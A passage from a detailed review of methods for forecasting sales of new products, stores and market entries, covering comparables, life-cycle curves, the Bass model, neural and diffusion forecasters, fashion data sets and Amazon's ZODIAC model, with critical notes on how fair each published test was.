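They report the symmetric MAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. It runs from 0 to 2. A forecast of twice the actual sales scores 0.67, four times scores 1.2, and ten times scores 1.64. Any positive forecast for a day or week without sales scores 2, which raises the errors for slow sellers.

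| Data set | Mean of all products | Best pretrained model | LightGBM on attributes | RAID | LightGBM with sales history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon sports | 1.78 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Amazon electronics | 1.78 | 1.45 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Amazon groceries | 1.74 | 1.46 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| M5 | 1.88 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| Favorita | 1.86 | 1.53 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
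| Olist (Brazil) | 1.91 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| 1C (Russia) | 1.91 | 1.52 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.06 |

Only the results in the last column use the product's own history. With no history, RAID had the lowest error on five of the seven retail datasets and LightGBM on the other two. Across all nine datasets, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two methods.

LightGBM is a fairly strong baseline that a planner could use. Each of its trees groups products by their attributes and predicts one value per group, so it resembles a category average with categories learned from the data. The mean of all products is a much weaker baseline. This experiment, too, lacks a plain category average, which would have shown how much of the accuracy requires a complicated model.

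The pretrained models cannot run on an empty input, so each received one value, the average of the series in the training period. If that was the product's own average, these models had information that no planner would have for a new product. They still did worse than RAID and LightGBM.

RAID without history beat LightGBM with history on the Olist and 1C data, and RAID's error was lower without history than with it on four of the nine datasets. A product's past sales should not normally make its forecast worse, so the two tests may have used different products or periods. The differences between the columns with and without history are therefore only a rough guide to how much past sales improve a forecast.

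RAID's other tests fit the distinction between level and shape. Among Amazon products, Arunkumar and colleagues found 55 pairs with very similar descriptions whose volumes differed at least tenfold. In the Echo Dot pair with the 112-fold gap, the scaled patterns had a correlation of 0.95. This pair was chosen as an illustration, but it shows how well a shape can transfer even when the level does not.

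They also asked general-purpose language models to forecast the first four weeks of sales from a product's description. On 20 Amazon electronics products, GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 119 times the actual volume and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 173 times. In a second test on 50 products, they gave Gemini the average weekly sales of five similar products. This brought its forecasts much closer to actual sales, with a median of 0.46 times the actual volume. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may estimate sales volume better.

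RAID's error fell sharply as the number of comparables rose from one to ten, stayed about the same up to 50 and increased beyond 100. Choosing comparables at random instead of by description raised the error by 8.4% on Amazon sports and 11.2% on Olist. These increases are modest, possibly because the same holidays and seasons affect even randomly chosen products.

### New-store tests on the Rossmann data

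Rossmann's 1,115 stores would suit a new-store test, since the data describe each store's assortment and its distance from the nearest competitor, but the published tests keep a few days of the store's sales. *Analytics of Business Time Series Using Machine Learning and Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports an error of 5.3% for one store with three days of history and 7.1% with two years, and *Bayesian Regression Approach for Building and Stacking Predictive Models* (2022) uses five days to estimate a store's sales level. The lower error with less data is probably chance, since it comes from a single store. The first paper's model also takes the store's average past sales as an input, so the three days of history supply the store's sales level, which a planner lacks before opening day.

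The usual benchmark for these data has the same problem. According to *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a review of public contests, the winning Rossmann model beat the median sales for each store, weekday, year and promotion status by 31%. A new store has no past sales from which to calculate this median. A planner could instead use the median for other stores of the same type. A strict test would withhold all of a store's sales from the model and compare its accuracy with that of this substitute median. No published study appears to have done this with the Rossmann data.

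### Simulated and real openings in Montreal

Tarighat's master's thesis at McGill University, *Domain Adaptation for Retail Demand Prediction* (2022), tested both simulated and real openings with data from 89 Couche-Tard convenience stores in Montreal. Tarighat simulated an opening for each store in turn by choosing an opening date and replacing all earlier sales with zeros. The models forecast the next day's sales of coffee or energy drinks from the previous 30 days of sales and prices. A parallel test treated individual products as new.

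Only the first day's forecast has no sales history. After that, real sales gradually replace the zeros, and the reported scores cover periods from the first 10 days to the first 180. The thesis is therefore a better test of forecasting during the first weeks and months of trading than of forecasting before the opening.

Tarighat trained gradient-boosted trees on five groups of existing stores: all of them, the 25 or 50 with the most similar sales, and the 25 or 50 nearest. Picking stores by similar sales requires sales data from the new store, so a planner could use only the other three groups before it opens. Tarighat also adapted the models to the new store's data, for example by giving more weight to existing stores' records that resembled it.

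In the simulated openings, the best adapted model was about as accurate in the first days as later, and more accurate than the models for established stores. Tarighat then repeated the test with a store that opened in June 2021. There, the adapted models were less accurate at first and improved as sales data arrived. For coffee, the unchanged model trained on all existing stores was the best for the first 60 days, and no model became as accurate as those for established stores. For energy drinks, an adapted model reached that accuracy after 120 days.

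Tarighat suggests that the simulated openings were easier to forecast because those stores were already established. The sales averages are consistent with this. Mean coffee sales were 135 at the new store and 386 at the existing ones, so using the existing stores' average as the forecast would have been 186% too high. For energy drinks, the averages were 65 and 81, and the same method would have been only 24% too high. A single store can therefore need a different sales adjustment for each category, which one estimate of its total sales would miss.

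This is still only one store. It may have been unusually small, and it opened during the pandemic, whereas the simulated openings used sales from before March 2020. The thesis also lacks a baseline that a planner could have used, such as average coffee sales at the nearest stores. It measures accuracy with R², which compares the model with a constant forecast at the new store's actual average. An unchanged model that predicts the shape of sales accurately can still score below zero if its level is wrong, and Tarighat's charts leave out the models that scored zero or less.

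## Records of real launches of new products

The hidden-history tests mostly used established products, whereas sales in a real launch often rise to a peak and then decline, sometimes within weeks. A product already on sale in another country has a record there, but for a product that nobody has sold before, a planner has only the histories of other products. Iyer and Dabbeeru mention that the planner can use these histories to match the new product to the life-cycle curves of earlier ones (their sales from launch to withdrawal) or to forecast from the new product's attributes.

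### Forecasting from comparables

The life-cycle method has four steps:

1. Choose earlier products that resemble the new one, and line up their sales by time since launch.
2. Divide each product's sales by its own total, so that every curve adds up to 100%.
3. Average the curves. If they differ a lot, sort them into groups first and average only the group that the new product seems to belong to.
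4. Multiply the average curve by a separate estimate of the new product's total sales.

Suppose a retailer is about to launch a backpack and has sold three similar ones.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack A | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 1,000 |
| Backpack B | 70 (35%) | 50 (25%) | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) | 200 |
| Backpack C | 75 (15%) | 175 (35%) | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) | 500 |
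| Average share | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 100% |
| Forecast for the new backpack | 180 | 180 | 150 | 90 | 600 |

The total of 600 comes from outside the curves, for example from a plan to stock 60 shops and a guess that each will sell ten. If the backpack sells 1,200 and follows the average shape exactly, each month's forecast is half of actual sales and the WAPE is 50%. An error of that size would not be surprising, because the three earlier totals differ by a factor of five.

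The grouping in step 3 matters because the average of a curve that peaks in the first week and one that peaks in the sixth matches neither. Hu, Acimovic and colleagues (2019) tested this grouping in *Forecasting new product life cycle curves*, using 170 Dell computer products that sold about four million units over three and a half years. They fitted simple shapes to each product's orders, including triangles, which rise and then fall, and trapezoids, which stay flat in between. More than 20% of the products had no flat stage.

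They then grouped products either by known characteristics or by the curves themselves. The supplement to their paper, *Appendix for “Forecasting New Product Life Cycle Curves”* (Hu, Acimovic and colleagues, 2017), gives the distance between two curves *X* and *Y* as

$$d(X,Y) = \frac{2}{1+e^{2c}}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (X_t - Y_t)^2}$$

where *c* runs from −1, if one curve rises whenever the other falls, to 1, if they move together. The first factor is 0.24 for curves that move together and 1.76 for curves that move in opposite directions. The researchers settled on four groups because adding more barely reduced the distances within each group.

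Grouping products helped only slightly. On 161 products, grouping by category reduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) by 3.4% compared with using one average curve, and grouping by curve shape reduced it by 5.0%. On the 45 products that also had forecasts from Dell, Dell's error was 1.9% higher than that of the single average curve. Overall, the best version had a mean absolute error 2% to 3% below Dell's. Grouping by curve shape also requires another way to assign a new product to a group, because it has no curve yet.

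These comparisons mostly test the shape of the curve. In the examples that Hu and colleagues plot, both forecasts have the same total, which is either the actual orders or Dell's own forecast of them. For one product, their curve had a MASE of 0.79 when scaled to actual orders and 3.53 when scaled to Dell's forecast. For the other, it was 0.77 either way. A wrong total therefore more than quadrupled the error for one product, whereas a better choice of curve typically reduces error by a few per cent. Waikar, in *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product*, quotes advice to treat the curve as a starting point and adjust it for what the planner knows, such as a coming promotion.

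### The Bass model

Instead of copying an earlier product's curve, a planner can copy the parameters of an equation that produces one. The best-known equation is the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some customers buy on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers influence them. In the notation of *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, sales in period *t* are

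$$x_t = \Bigl(p + q\,\frac{X_{t-1}}{m}\Bigr)\,(m - X_{t-1})$$

Here *m* is the market potential, the number of customers who will eventually buy, and *X* is the number who have bought so far. The second bracket is the number who have yet to buy, and the first is the share of them who buy in this period. That share starts at *p*, the innovation coefficient, and rises as more people own the product, at a rate set by *q*, the imitation coefficient.

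Dividing both sides by *m* leaves an equation for market shares that contains only *p* and *q*, so *m* sets the level of the sales curve, and *p* and *q* set its shape. In the continuous version of the model, sales peak ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) periods after launch. That is about 6 periods for *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.4, and about 18 for *p* = 0.005 and *q* = 0.2.

To forecast before a launch, the planner fits the model to earlier products with complete histories and averages their values of *p* and *q*. The planner can also regress those values on the products' attributes and use the fitted equation to predict *p* and *q* for the new product. The planner estimates the market potential separately, for instance from the number of households that could use the product.

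The first few periods of sales are often too little to correct a wrong *m*. Here are two made-up products with *q* = 0.4.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Eventual buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.03, *m* = 1,000 | 30 | 41 | 54 | 70 | 1,000 |
| *p* = 0.005, *m* = 6,000 | 30 | 42 | 58 | 80 | 6,000 |

With ordinary noise in the data, nobody could tell these products apart after three periods, even though one will reach six times as many customers. In the earlier restaurant example, one day's sales revealed most of the branch's sales level because the branch had a stable average, which a product with growing sales does not have.

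The model also counts buyers rather than units sold. According to *Forecasting*, most work on new products has predicted adoption, the number of customers who buy at least once, and has left out repeat purchases. Adoption is a better guide to sales for washing machines, which people rarely replace, than for snacks, which they buy often.

### Generating a whole life cycle

The Bass model allows only one family of curves. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, generate the curve with a neural network instead. Their "diffusion" is the noise-removing kind that RAID also uses, and has nothing to do with the spread of a product among customers. Before a launch, the method works as follows:

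1. It takes fixed descriptors of the new product. For an Intel processor these are its generation, core count, clock speed and average selling price.
2. It searches a reference library of earlier products for those with the closest descriptors, and encodes their complete sales curves as numbers.
3. The descriptors and the encoded curves set the starting state of a recurrent network.
4. The diffusion part draws a value for the first week, the network updates its state with that value, and the diffusion part draws the second week, and so on to the end of the horizon.
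5. Repeating step 4 many times gives a range of possible life cycles.

Once the product is on sale, its real figures replace the generated ones in step 4, and the model does not need retraining.

The first test used weekly sales of 86 Intel processors, with up to 187 weeks of data for each. For forecasts 1 to 8 weeks ahead, the mean absolute error was 15% lower than that of TiGo-ETS, the strongest baseline, and 53% lower than that of the Bass model. For forecasts 9 to 16 weeks ahead, it was 15% and 43% lower, respectively. TiGo-ETS combines many life-cycle curves. *Smith Research Develops Model to Address Product Life Cycle Forecasting* (Maryland Smith Research, 2025) describes it as a method for forecasting both before and after launch.

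These errors probably leave out much of the uncertainty about the level of sales. Zhou and colleagues divide each processor's sales by its highest weekly sales, which nobody knows before launch, and they don't describe a way to estimate that peak. The average selling price may also include prices from after the launch.

The second test forecast daily "likes" for 12 open language models on the website Hugging Face, during 24 periods when they were on its trending list. All the methods used the first five days to forecast the next five. The new method's error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.38, compared with 0.45 for TiGo-ETS. Removing the reference library of earlier curves raised the error by 13%, and removing the descriptors raised it by 5%. A language model can trend several times, so the start of a trending period is not always a launch.

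Neither test gives a separate error for forecasts made before the first observation. The only direct comparison is a plot of one trending period, in which the forecast made in advance has a wide range. The forecast made after five days has a narrower range and follows the turning points more closely. This improvement is expected, but one example cannot show how much accuracy five days of data add.

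Zhou and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast errors build up when the network uses its own generated values as input. The limit applies to the gap between the trained network and the best possible network of the same design, so it gives no guarantee about actual sales.

### Fashion launches: attributes, images and searches

Fashion companies launch thousands of products a year and sell most of them for a single season. *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting* (Avogaro, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers have tried to forecast sales of such products. Early models used a table of attributes, such as category, colour and fabric. In 2020, researchers added product photographs, because much of a garment's appeal is hard to put in a table. Later models added Google search trends, then web photographs showing what was in fashion in earlier periods. After that, researchers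 began using diffusion models.

Much of this work uses VISUELLE, a data set that Skenderi, Joppi and colleagues released with their forecasting model in *Well Googled is Half Done* (2021). It covers 5,577 products that the Italian company Nunalie sold in 100 shops between 2016 and 2019. The newest 497 products form the test set, and the main score is the WAPE over each product's first six weeks.

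Their model converts the photograph, the three attributes and the release date into numbers with separate networks and merges them. Another network processes a year of Google searches for the product's category, colour and fabric, all from before the release. An attention layer picks out the parts of the search history most relevant to the product, and the model forecasts every week's sales at once. A version that forecast one week at a time, as the life-cycle model above does, had an error 4.4 points higher.

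The table gives the results for different inputs. The first three rows average the sales of the 11 most similar earlier products.

| Method | WAPE |
|---|---|
| Average of similar products, by attributes | 59.8% |
| Average of similar products, by photograph | 62.2% |
| Average of similar products, by both | 61.3% |
| Network with attributes only | 62.6% |
| Network with photograph only | 56.4% |
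| Network with searches only | 58.2% |
| Network with attributes and photograph | 56.7% |
| Network with attributes and searches | 56.8% |
| Network with all three | 55.2% |

Adding photographs to the network that had only attributes reduced the error by 5.9 points, adding search data reduced it by 5.8, and adding both reduced it by 7.4. The two inputs overlap, since search data reduced the error by only 1.5 points once the network had photographs. But the attributes-only network did worse than a plain average of similar products, and the full model's error was 4.6 points, or about 8%, lower than that average's. None of these models used price, so the gain is over forecasts based on category, colour, fabric and release date, and it might be smaller if the models also included price.

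The result for searches alone is surprising because the search history shows public interest in the words that describe a product but contains nothing about the individual garment. It depends only on the product's category, colour, fabric and release date, so two white cotton cardigans released on the same day have identical histories.

Newer methods have lowered the error further. The best method in the survey's comparison uses web photographs and has an error of 52.3%, or about half of sales. The two methods with the lowest errors in Avogaro and colleagues' table use search data, although the paper says that models without outside data do better.

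Skenderi and colleagues also tested methods for choosing the size of the first order, which a planner has to decide before the launch. Nunalie's rule was to take the average six-week sales of last year's products with the same category, colour and fabric, and add 60%. Compared with that rule, averaging similar products reduced the error in the six-week total by 14%, and the full model reduced it by 16%. Averaging, which needs no neural network, therefore achieved more than four-fifths of the full model's improvement. The absolute errors are hard to interpret, because the error in the six-week total is more than six times the average weekly error, which is impossible if both use the same units.

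The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the company, because part of the rule's measured error may have been deliberate spare stock. A shop may order more than it expects to sell so that it does not run out, and the researchers report that Nunalie's products never sold out in their first six weeks.

### Predicting the level from rated attributes

Comparables are least useful for a product unlike anything before it. In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how many people own a technology from how people perceive it. They surveyed 678 American adults in 2022 about 65 consumer technologies. Respondents said which ones their household owned and rated some of those they knew on qualities such as usefulness and ease of use. A second survey in 2025 measured ownership again. The researchers also had two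 language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate the technologies on the same qualities.

One study predicted ownership of each of 65 technologies using a regression fitted to the other 64. The inputs were the technology's age and four ratings: usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and whether other people favour it.

| Prediction | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other technologies | 15.1 |
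| Age of the technology only | 14.4 |
| Age and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and GPT-5.5 ratings | 7.5 |
| Age and Opus 4.7 ratings | 7.1 |

This is evidence that attributes can predict the level, the harder part of a launch forecast, across very different products. The ratings did not help predict changes in ownership between 2022 and 2025, although ownership of most of the technologies barely changed in that period.

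The language models' advantage may come partly from hindsight. They rated the products in 2026, when it was widely known which ones had become common, and a product may seem easier to use because everyone owns it. Vartanova and colleagues compared older and newer versions of each model on recently launched products and found no sign that information about how a product had fared shifted the ratings. But the training data for every version included the outcomes of the 65 main technologies, so the test cannot rule out hindsight for those. The human raters also judged products that were already on the market.

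In a cleaner test now under way, the researchers published predictions of 2027 ownership for 11 products launched in 2025 and 2026, including 1.0% (Opus) and 0.4% (GPT) for the 1X Neo, a humanoid home robot. All the predictions are below 8%, so an average error of 7 points would make them useless, though errors tend to be smaller for products that few people own.

### What launch records leave out

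All of these methods learn from records of past launches, which show what a shop sold. This can differ from what customers wanted. When a product sells out, recorded sales stop at the amount in stock. Suppose demand varies between new products with *σ* = 0.5, as in the earlier examples, and a retailer orders the median demand for each. Half of the products sell out, and average recorded sales are 25% below average demand. If the retailer bases next season's orders on those records, it will order too little again.

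Stock-outs also distort the shape of the sales curve. If customers want 100 units a week and the shop has 240 in stock, it records weekly sales of 100, 100, 40 and 0. The product looks as if it went out of fashion in the third week, so a method that groups products by their curves would put it with real failures. Zero sales are ambiguous in general. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a study of auctions for products that may have no sales history, notes that zero sales conceal part of demand.

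A large first order can also increase sales, because the product may reach more shops and get more display space, and the retailer may discount whatever is left. The product's sales then partly reflect how well the buyers expected it to do. A model trained on these records can predict sales accurately as long as buyers keep ordering the same way, but still be a poor guide to how much they should order.

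*Initial Demand Prediction for New Fashion Products in the Fast Fashion Industry* (2026) reports an attempt to correct for lost sales at a Turkish fast-fashion company. The method adjusts sales recorded during stock-outs using the sell-through rate, the share of available stock that sold. For example, a simple correction of this kind would estimate demand of about 80 units for a shop that sold its last 40 by the middle of the week. The researchers also added training examples based on similar products and gave more weight to the early weeks.

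The model had lower errors than the company's initial expert-based allocations, and its average bias for high-demand items was over 19% smaller. High-demand items are the most likely to sell out, so a stock-out correction should help them most. But the method changed several things at once, so the 19% can't be attributed to that correction alone. Nobody can observe how much a sold-out product would have sold, so any such correction relies on an assumption about the missing demand.

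Leaving failed products out of the records causes the opposite error, making forecasts too high. Vartanova and colleagues name missing data on unsuccessful products as a recurring weakness of forecasting by analogy. Suppose a retailer launches ten products. Six sell 200 units a week, and the other four sell 50 and are soon withdrawn, so the average launch sells 140. If the records omit the four failures, the comparables average 200, and a forecast based on them is 43% too high for an average launch. The Hugging Face data have the same gap because they exclude language models that never reached the trending list. A retailer can avoid this by keeping the records of withdrawn products and including them whenever it chooses comparables.

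## Existing products entering a new marketplace

A forecast for a product that sells well in the United States and is about to go on sale in Germany can use two kinds of sales records. The product's American sales show how popular it is in one market, and German sales of similar products show German demand for that kind of product. Amazon's *4 tools to guide your global market entry strategy* describes a tool that shows sellers estimated first-year sales potential in other countries, and Amazon's *Expand your global catalog with Marketplace Product Guidance* attributes its demand estimates to machine learning models.

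Yakushin and colleagues appear to have published the most direct test of such forecasts. They work at Amazon but do not link their model, ZODIAC, to this tool. They forecast sales of products that were already covered by American sellers' records and were entering the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain or Japan. They trained a separate model for each country on more than 250,000 offers, where an offer is one product launched by one seller. Each forecast is a single figure for the first 365 days, so the test measures only the level of sales, not their timing within the year.

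### A stand-in for the missing history

For each offer, ZODIAC receives 12 months of units sold, sales revenue and page views from the United States. It also receives 190 fixed inputs, including the product's category, price and brand and the seller's reputation. In place of the missing German record, it uses the same three monthly series averaged over similar offers in Germany. The matching has three steps, each looser than the one before:

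1. Convert the products to numerical vectors that represent their meaning, find the German offers with the most similar vectors, and give closer matches more weight.
2. If that does not work, average the offers in the same category and price band, with equal weights.
3. If that fails too, average everything in the category.

This is the old method of averaging comparables, except that the average is an input to the model instead of the forecast, and the model can learn how much weight to give it.

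*Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries*, an older study of six products in 31 countries, gives a reason to use records from both countries. Its statistical model separates the effects of the product from those of the country. Other products' records in the target country did more to explain how many people eventually bought (the level), while the same product's record abroad did more to explain how quickly they bought (the shape). Developed and developing countries also differed more in level than in shape. The eventual share of buyers averaged 0.52 in developed countries and 0.17 in developing ones, but sales took only 18% longer to peak in the developing countries.

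### Separating whether a product sells from how much

The core of ZODIAC is a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network that works through the six series month by month and keeps a running summary. Further layers combine the final summary with the fixed inputs and produce two numbers: the probability *p* that the product sells at all, and the quantity *r* it will sell if it does. The forecast is their product:

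$$\hat y = p \times r$$

A product with an 80% chance of selling (*p* = 0.8) and a likely quantity of 50 units if it sells gets a forecast of 40. Predicting the chance and the quantity separately is useful because many launches sell nothing, and one smooth curve describes such data badly. The split is most useful when the inputs help predict which products will fail. If *p* is 0.8 for every product, it only lowers every forecast by a fifth.

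Yakushin and colleagues give different figures for how common the zeros are: about 30% of launches in their summary, but 15–25% within 90 days and 5–10% within 365 days in their description of the data. They report results only for 365 days, where the 5–10% figure seems to apply, so excess zeros may have been a fairly small problem in the forecasts they scored.

Like ZODIAC, *A two stage statistical framework for cold start spare part demand forecasting*, by Nathan, Reddy and colleagues, separates the chance of any demand from its size. Iyer and Dabbeeru instead handled zeros by training their retail models with the Tweedie loss, as many entrants in the M5 competition did. This loss treats total sales as the sum of a random number of purchases of random size, so a total of zero has a positive probability. If the expected number of purchases is 0.7, that probability is about 50%. The model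 needs only one output, but its chance of a zero is tied to expected sales, whereas ZODIAC can vary the two separately.

### Penalising forecasts that are too high

Unsold stock in a foreign warehouse can cost a seller more than a missed sale. ZODIAC's training loss reflects this by combining a penalty for wrong probabilities with a lopsided penalty for wrong quantities:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{any sale}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{size}}, \qquad \ell_i = \begin{cases} \gamma\,(r_i - y_i)^2 & \text{if } r_i > y_i \\ (r_i - y_i)^2 & \text{if } r_i \le y_i \end{cases}$$

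The size loss is the average of *ℓ* over products that sold something, divided by the variance of their sales. The weight *α* sets the balance between the two parts, and *γ* sets how much worse it is to forecast too high than too low.

Suppose a product is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units. The loss is lowest at a forecast of 100 units with *γ* = 1, 75 with *γ* = 3, and 51 with *γ* = 100. A large *γ* therefore pushes the forecast almost to the worst case of 50 units.

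### Results after a year

Yakushin and colleagues compared ZODIAC with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data; AutoGluon, which automatically trains and combines many standard models; and the Temporal Fusion Transformer from the hidden-history tests. All figures are percentages.

| WAPE by destination | ZODIAC | TabPFN | AutoGluon | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 81 | 91 | 88 | 100 |
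| Germany | 81 | 91 | 121 | 96 |
| Japan | 80 | 91 | 102 | 108 |
| France | 81 | 94 | 111 | 124 |
| Italy | 80 | 94 | 101 | 113 |
| Spain | 78 | 91 | 111 | 110 |
| Average | 80 | 92 | 106 | 109 |
| Average share of forecasts above actual sales | 39 | 71 | 77 | 84 |

ZODIAC had the lowest error in every country, and its errors barely differed between countries. On average, AutoGluon and the Temporal Fusion Transformer did worse than a forecast of zero for every product.

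These results include offers that had some sales history in the target country, perhaps because another seller already offered the same product there. Between 70% and 80% of the offers had none. The paper gives no separate error for the offers without history, and that error may well be higher than 80%.

### What an 80% error means for an order

In this made-up example, a seller orders exactly what the model forecasts for five products. The WAPE is 80% and two of the five forecasts are above actual sales, similar to ZODIAC's results.

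| Product | Forecast and order | Demand | Left over | Missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 160 | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 120 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 140 | 240 | 0 | 100 |
| E | 120 | 600 | 0 | 480 |
| Total | 600 | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |

A third of the stock stays in the warehouse, and the seller still misses 60% of demand, mostly on one product that did far better than expected. Using the same forecast of 120 for every product would also give a WAPE of 80% here.

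The lognormal model from earlier gives a rough range for a single product. If each forecast is the median of what the product might sell, a WAPE of 80% corresponds to *σ* = 1.28, and about two-thirds of products sell within a factor of 3.6 of their forecast. For a forecast of 100 units, that range is 28 to 360 units.

With a range that wide, the size of the order depends heavily on costs. One more unit is worth ordering as long as the expected profit from selling it exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The best order is therefore the quantity that demand stays below with probability

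$$\frac{\text{profit lost per missed sale}}{\text{profit lost per missed sale} + \text{cost per leftover unit}}$$

If a missed sale costs €2 and a leftover unit €6, this is 25%, and the seller in the example should order 42 units. If the costs are swapped, the seller should order 237, although the forecast is still 100. A single value of *γ* for a whole country cannot suit both sellers, so a range of likely sales would be more useful to them than a forecast that is already biased low.

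ZODIAC can produce a range of sales forecasts by running its network many times with different parts randomly switched off. Each run estimates average sales, so the range leaves out most of the random variation in an individual product's sales and is probably too narrow for setting order quantities. The paper does not report how often actual sales fell within the range.

A seller who can restock within weeks has less need for these forecasts. The seller can send 30 units and watch the first month's sales, which limits the loss from a bad forecast. The yearly forecast can still help the seller decide which products to try first.

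### Testing the parts on altered Walmart data

Because Amazon's data are confidential, Yakushin and colleagues tested the design on an altered version of the Walmart data in M5. The inputs came from one store, and the sales to be forecast came from another. The researchers set 70% of those sales to zero and trained four versions of the model.

| Version | WAPE | Forecasts above actual sales |
|---|---|---|
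| One output, *γ* = 1 | 76% | 80% |
| One output, *γ* = 100 | 64% | 65% |
| Two outputs, *γ* = 1 | 47% | 58% |
| Two outputs, *γ* = 100 | 57% | 48% |

Adding a second output, the probability of any sale, cut the error from 76% to 47%. The lopsided loss helped the one-output model but raised the two-output model's error from 47% to 57%. Yakushin and colleagues explain that the probability already lowers the forecasts for likely failures, so the extra penalty pushes the remaining forecasts too low. In the Amazon tests, they tuned *γ* separately for each country.

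The large gain from the second output probably doesn't carry over to Amazon's yearly forecasts. Identifying zeros helps much more when they make up 70% of the data than when they make up 5–10%. The artificial zeros must also have been easy to predict, while real failures may be much harder. If the researchers had picked the zeros at random, each product would more likely than not have sold nothing, and no forecast could have been expected to beat a WAPE of 100%. A WAPE of 47% is possible only if most of the zeros can be predicted from the inputs.

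The comparison with the one-output version may also be unfair. The paper's loss equation trains the quantity prediction only on products that sold. If the experiment used that equation, the one-output version was never trained on products with zero sales, and an ordinary regression trained on all the products would have been a fairer baseline.

None of the four versions removes the stand-in history or the source store's sales, so the test also doesn't show how much each one contributes, which is the most important question for transfer.

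### How fair the comparison was

ZODIAC had a considerable advantage in tuning. Yakushin and colleagues tried 200 configurations of it for each country, at about five minutes per run. AutoGluon had a search budget of two hours, and TabPFN could use only 20,000 of the 250,000 or more available records. Each run of the Temporal Fusion Transformer took about four hours, so the researchers ran it only once, with default settings, and its poor results are therefore weak evidence against that kind of network.

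Part of ZODIAC's lead may also come from forecasting lower numbers rather than from having better information about the product. Forecasting the median minimizes expected WAPE, and the median is far below the average when a few products sell much more than the rest. At *σ* = 1.28, a correct forecast of the average would have a WAPE of 96% and exceed actual sales 74% of the time, close to TabPFN's 92% and 71%. A forecast of the median from the same information would have a WAPE of 80%.

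Yakushin and colleagues consider forecasts unbiased when 50% of them exceed actual sales, and argue that TabPFN cannot reach this share because its users cannot change its loss. But users can scale any model's forecasts, for example by multiplying them by 0.5. They could have run a simple test by choosing a multiplier on past launches and measuring how much of the gap remained. The Temporal Fusion Transformer can also produce lower quantiles directly.

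The researchers did not compare ZODIAC with pretrained time series models, arguing that these expect a single series and cannot take ZODIAC's mix of inputs. They also did not compare it with the average sales of similar products, which they had already computed as a stand-in for the new product's history. Adding up the 12 months of that average gives a yearly forecast. Without this comparison, readers cannot tell how much the American record and the neural network improve on a forecast made from the target country's market data alone.

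Outsiders cannot run the comparison on the same data, but they may be able to approximate it with the public data set in *Cross-Market Product Recommendation* (2021), which covers products and reviews on 18 Amazon marketplaces. The paper uses data from one country to improve product recommendations in another. Review counts could stand in for sales, but only loosely, because customers in different countries may not review equally often.

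Amazon uses ZODIAC to score more than 42 million items a week, but the model was trained on products that sellers had chosen to launch. Sellers presumably picked products they expected to do well abroad, so forecasts for other products may be too high.

### Films, delivery districts and chains in new cities

Film studios face a similar problem because American films often open at home before they open abroad. In *A Bayesian Model to Forecast New Product Performance*, Chintagunta and Neelamegham forecast a film's first-week attendance in each country. Their model lets the effects of screens, stars and genre differ between countries while sharing information among them, much like the partial pooling described earlier. It can also use the film's domestic results once they are available.

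Chicago Booth's *Progressively Predicting New Product Performance* reports a test of a forecasting method on ten films, including *Toy Story* and *Waterworld*. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 43.3% across the international markets and 45.2% in the United States, so foreign openings were about as hard to forecast as domestic ones. Errors ranged from 21% in Japan and 22.4% in Germany to 64.5% in the United Kingdom and 69% in Brazil, but with so few films, one surprise hit can change a country's figure greatly. Chicago Booth does not give separate errors for forecasts made before and after the domestic release, which would show how much the American result helped.

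These errors are much lower than ZODIAC's, though MAPE and WAPE are not directly comparable. Films also have an unusually good indicator in the number of screens, which was the most important influence on attendance in every country and has no equivalent for a small seller's listing on Amazon. Distributors probably book more screens for films they expect to succeed, so the model indirectly uses their judgement.

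A country's location was a poor predictor of its audiences' taste in films. Audiences in Germany, Sweden, South Africa and the United States leaned towards romances, while those in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Italy preferred action films. A studio that used British results to forecast German ones because the countries are close might have used the wrong country's data.

The closest accuracy figures for a business entering a new city are for delivery orders. *BRIDGE* (Tang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on one Chinese city and applied it to another without further training. Each city has about 30 districts, and the researchers hid the history of ten in the target city. The model describes each district using map and population data. It then finds eight past situations from similar districts in the source city at the same time of day, and uses what happened next to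 correct its forecast.

With Chongqing as the source, the mean absolute error was 5.18 orders per period in Hangzhou, 4.00 in Shanghai and 2.92 in Yantai. These errors are 2% to 7% below those of the strongest competing model. The forecasts explained at least 90% of the variance. But the model also received the latest orders from the other 20 or so districts, and it forecast only 24 periods ahead. This test resembles the case of a chain adding branches in a city it already serves. A chain with no branches there would not have recent orders from which to estimate the city's level of demand. The comparison also does not include a plain average of similar districts.

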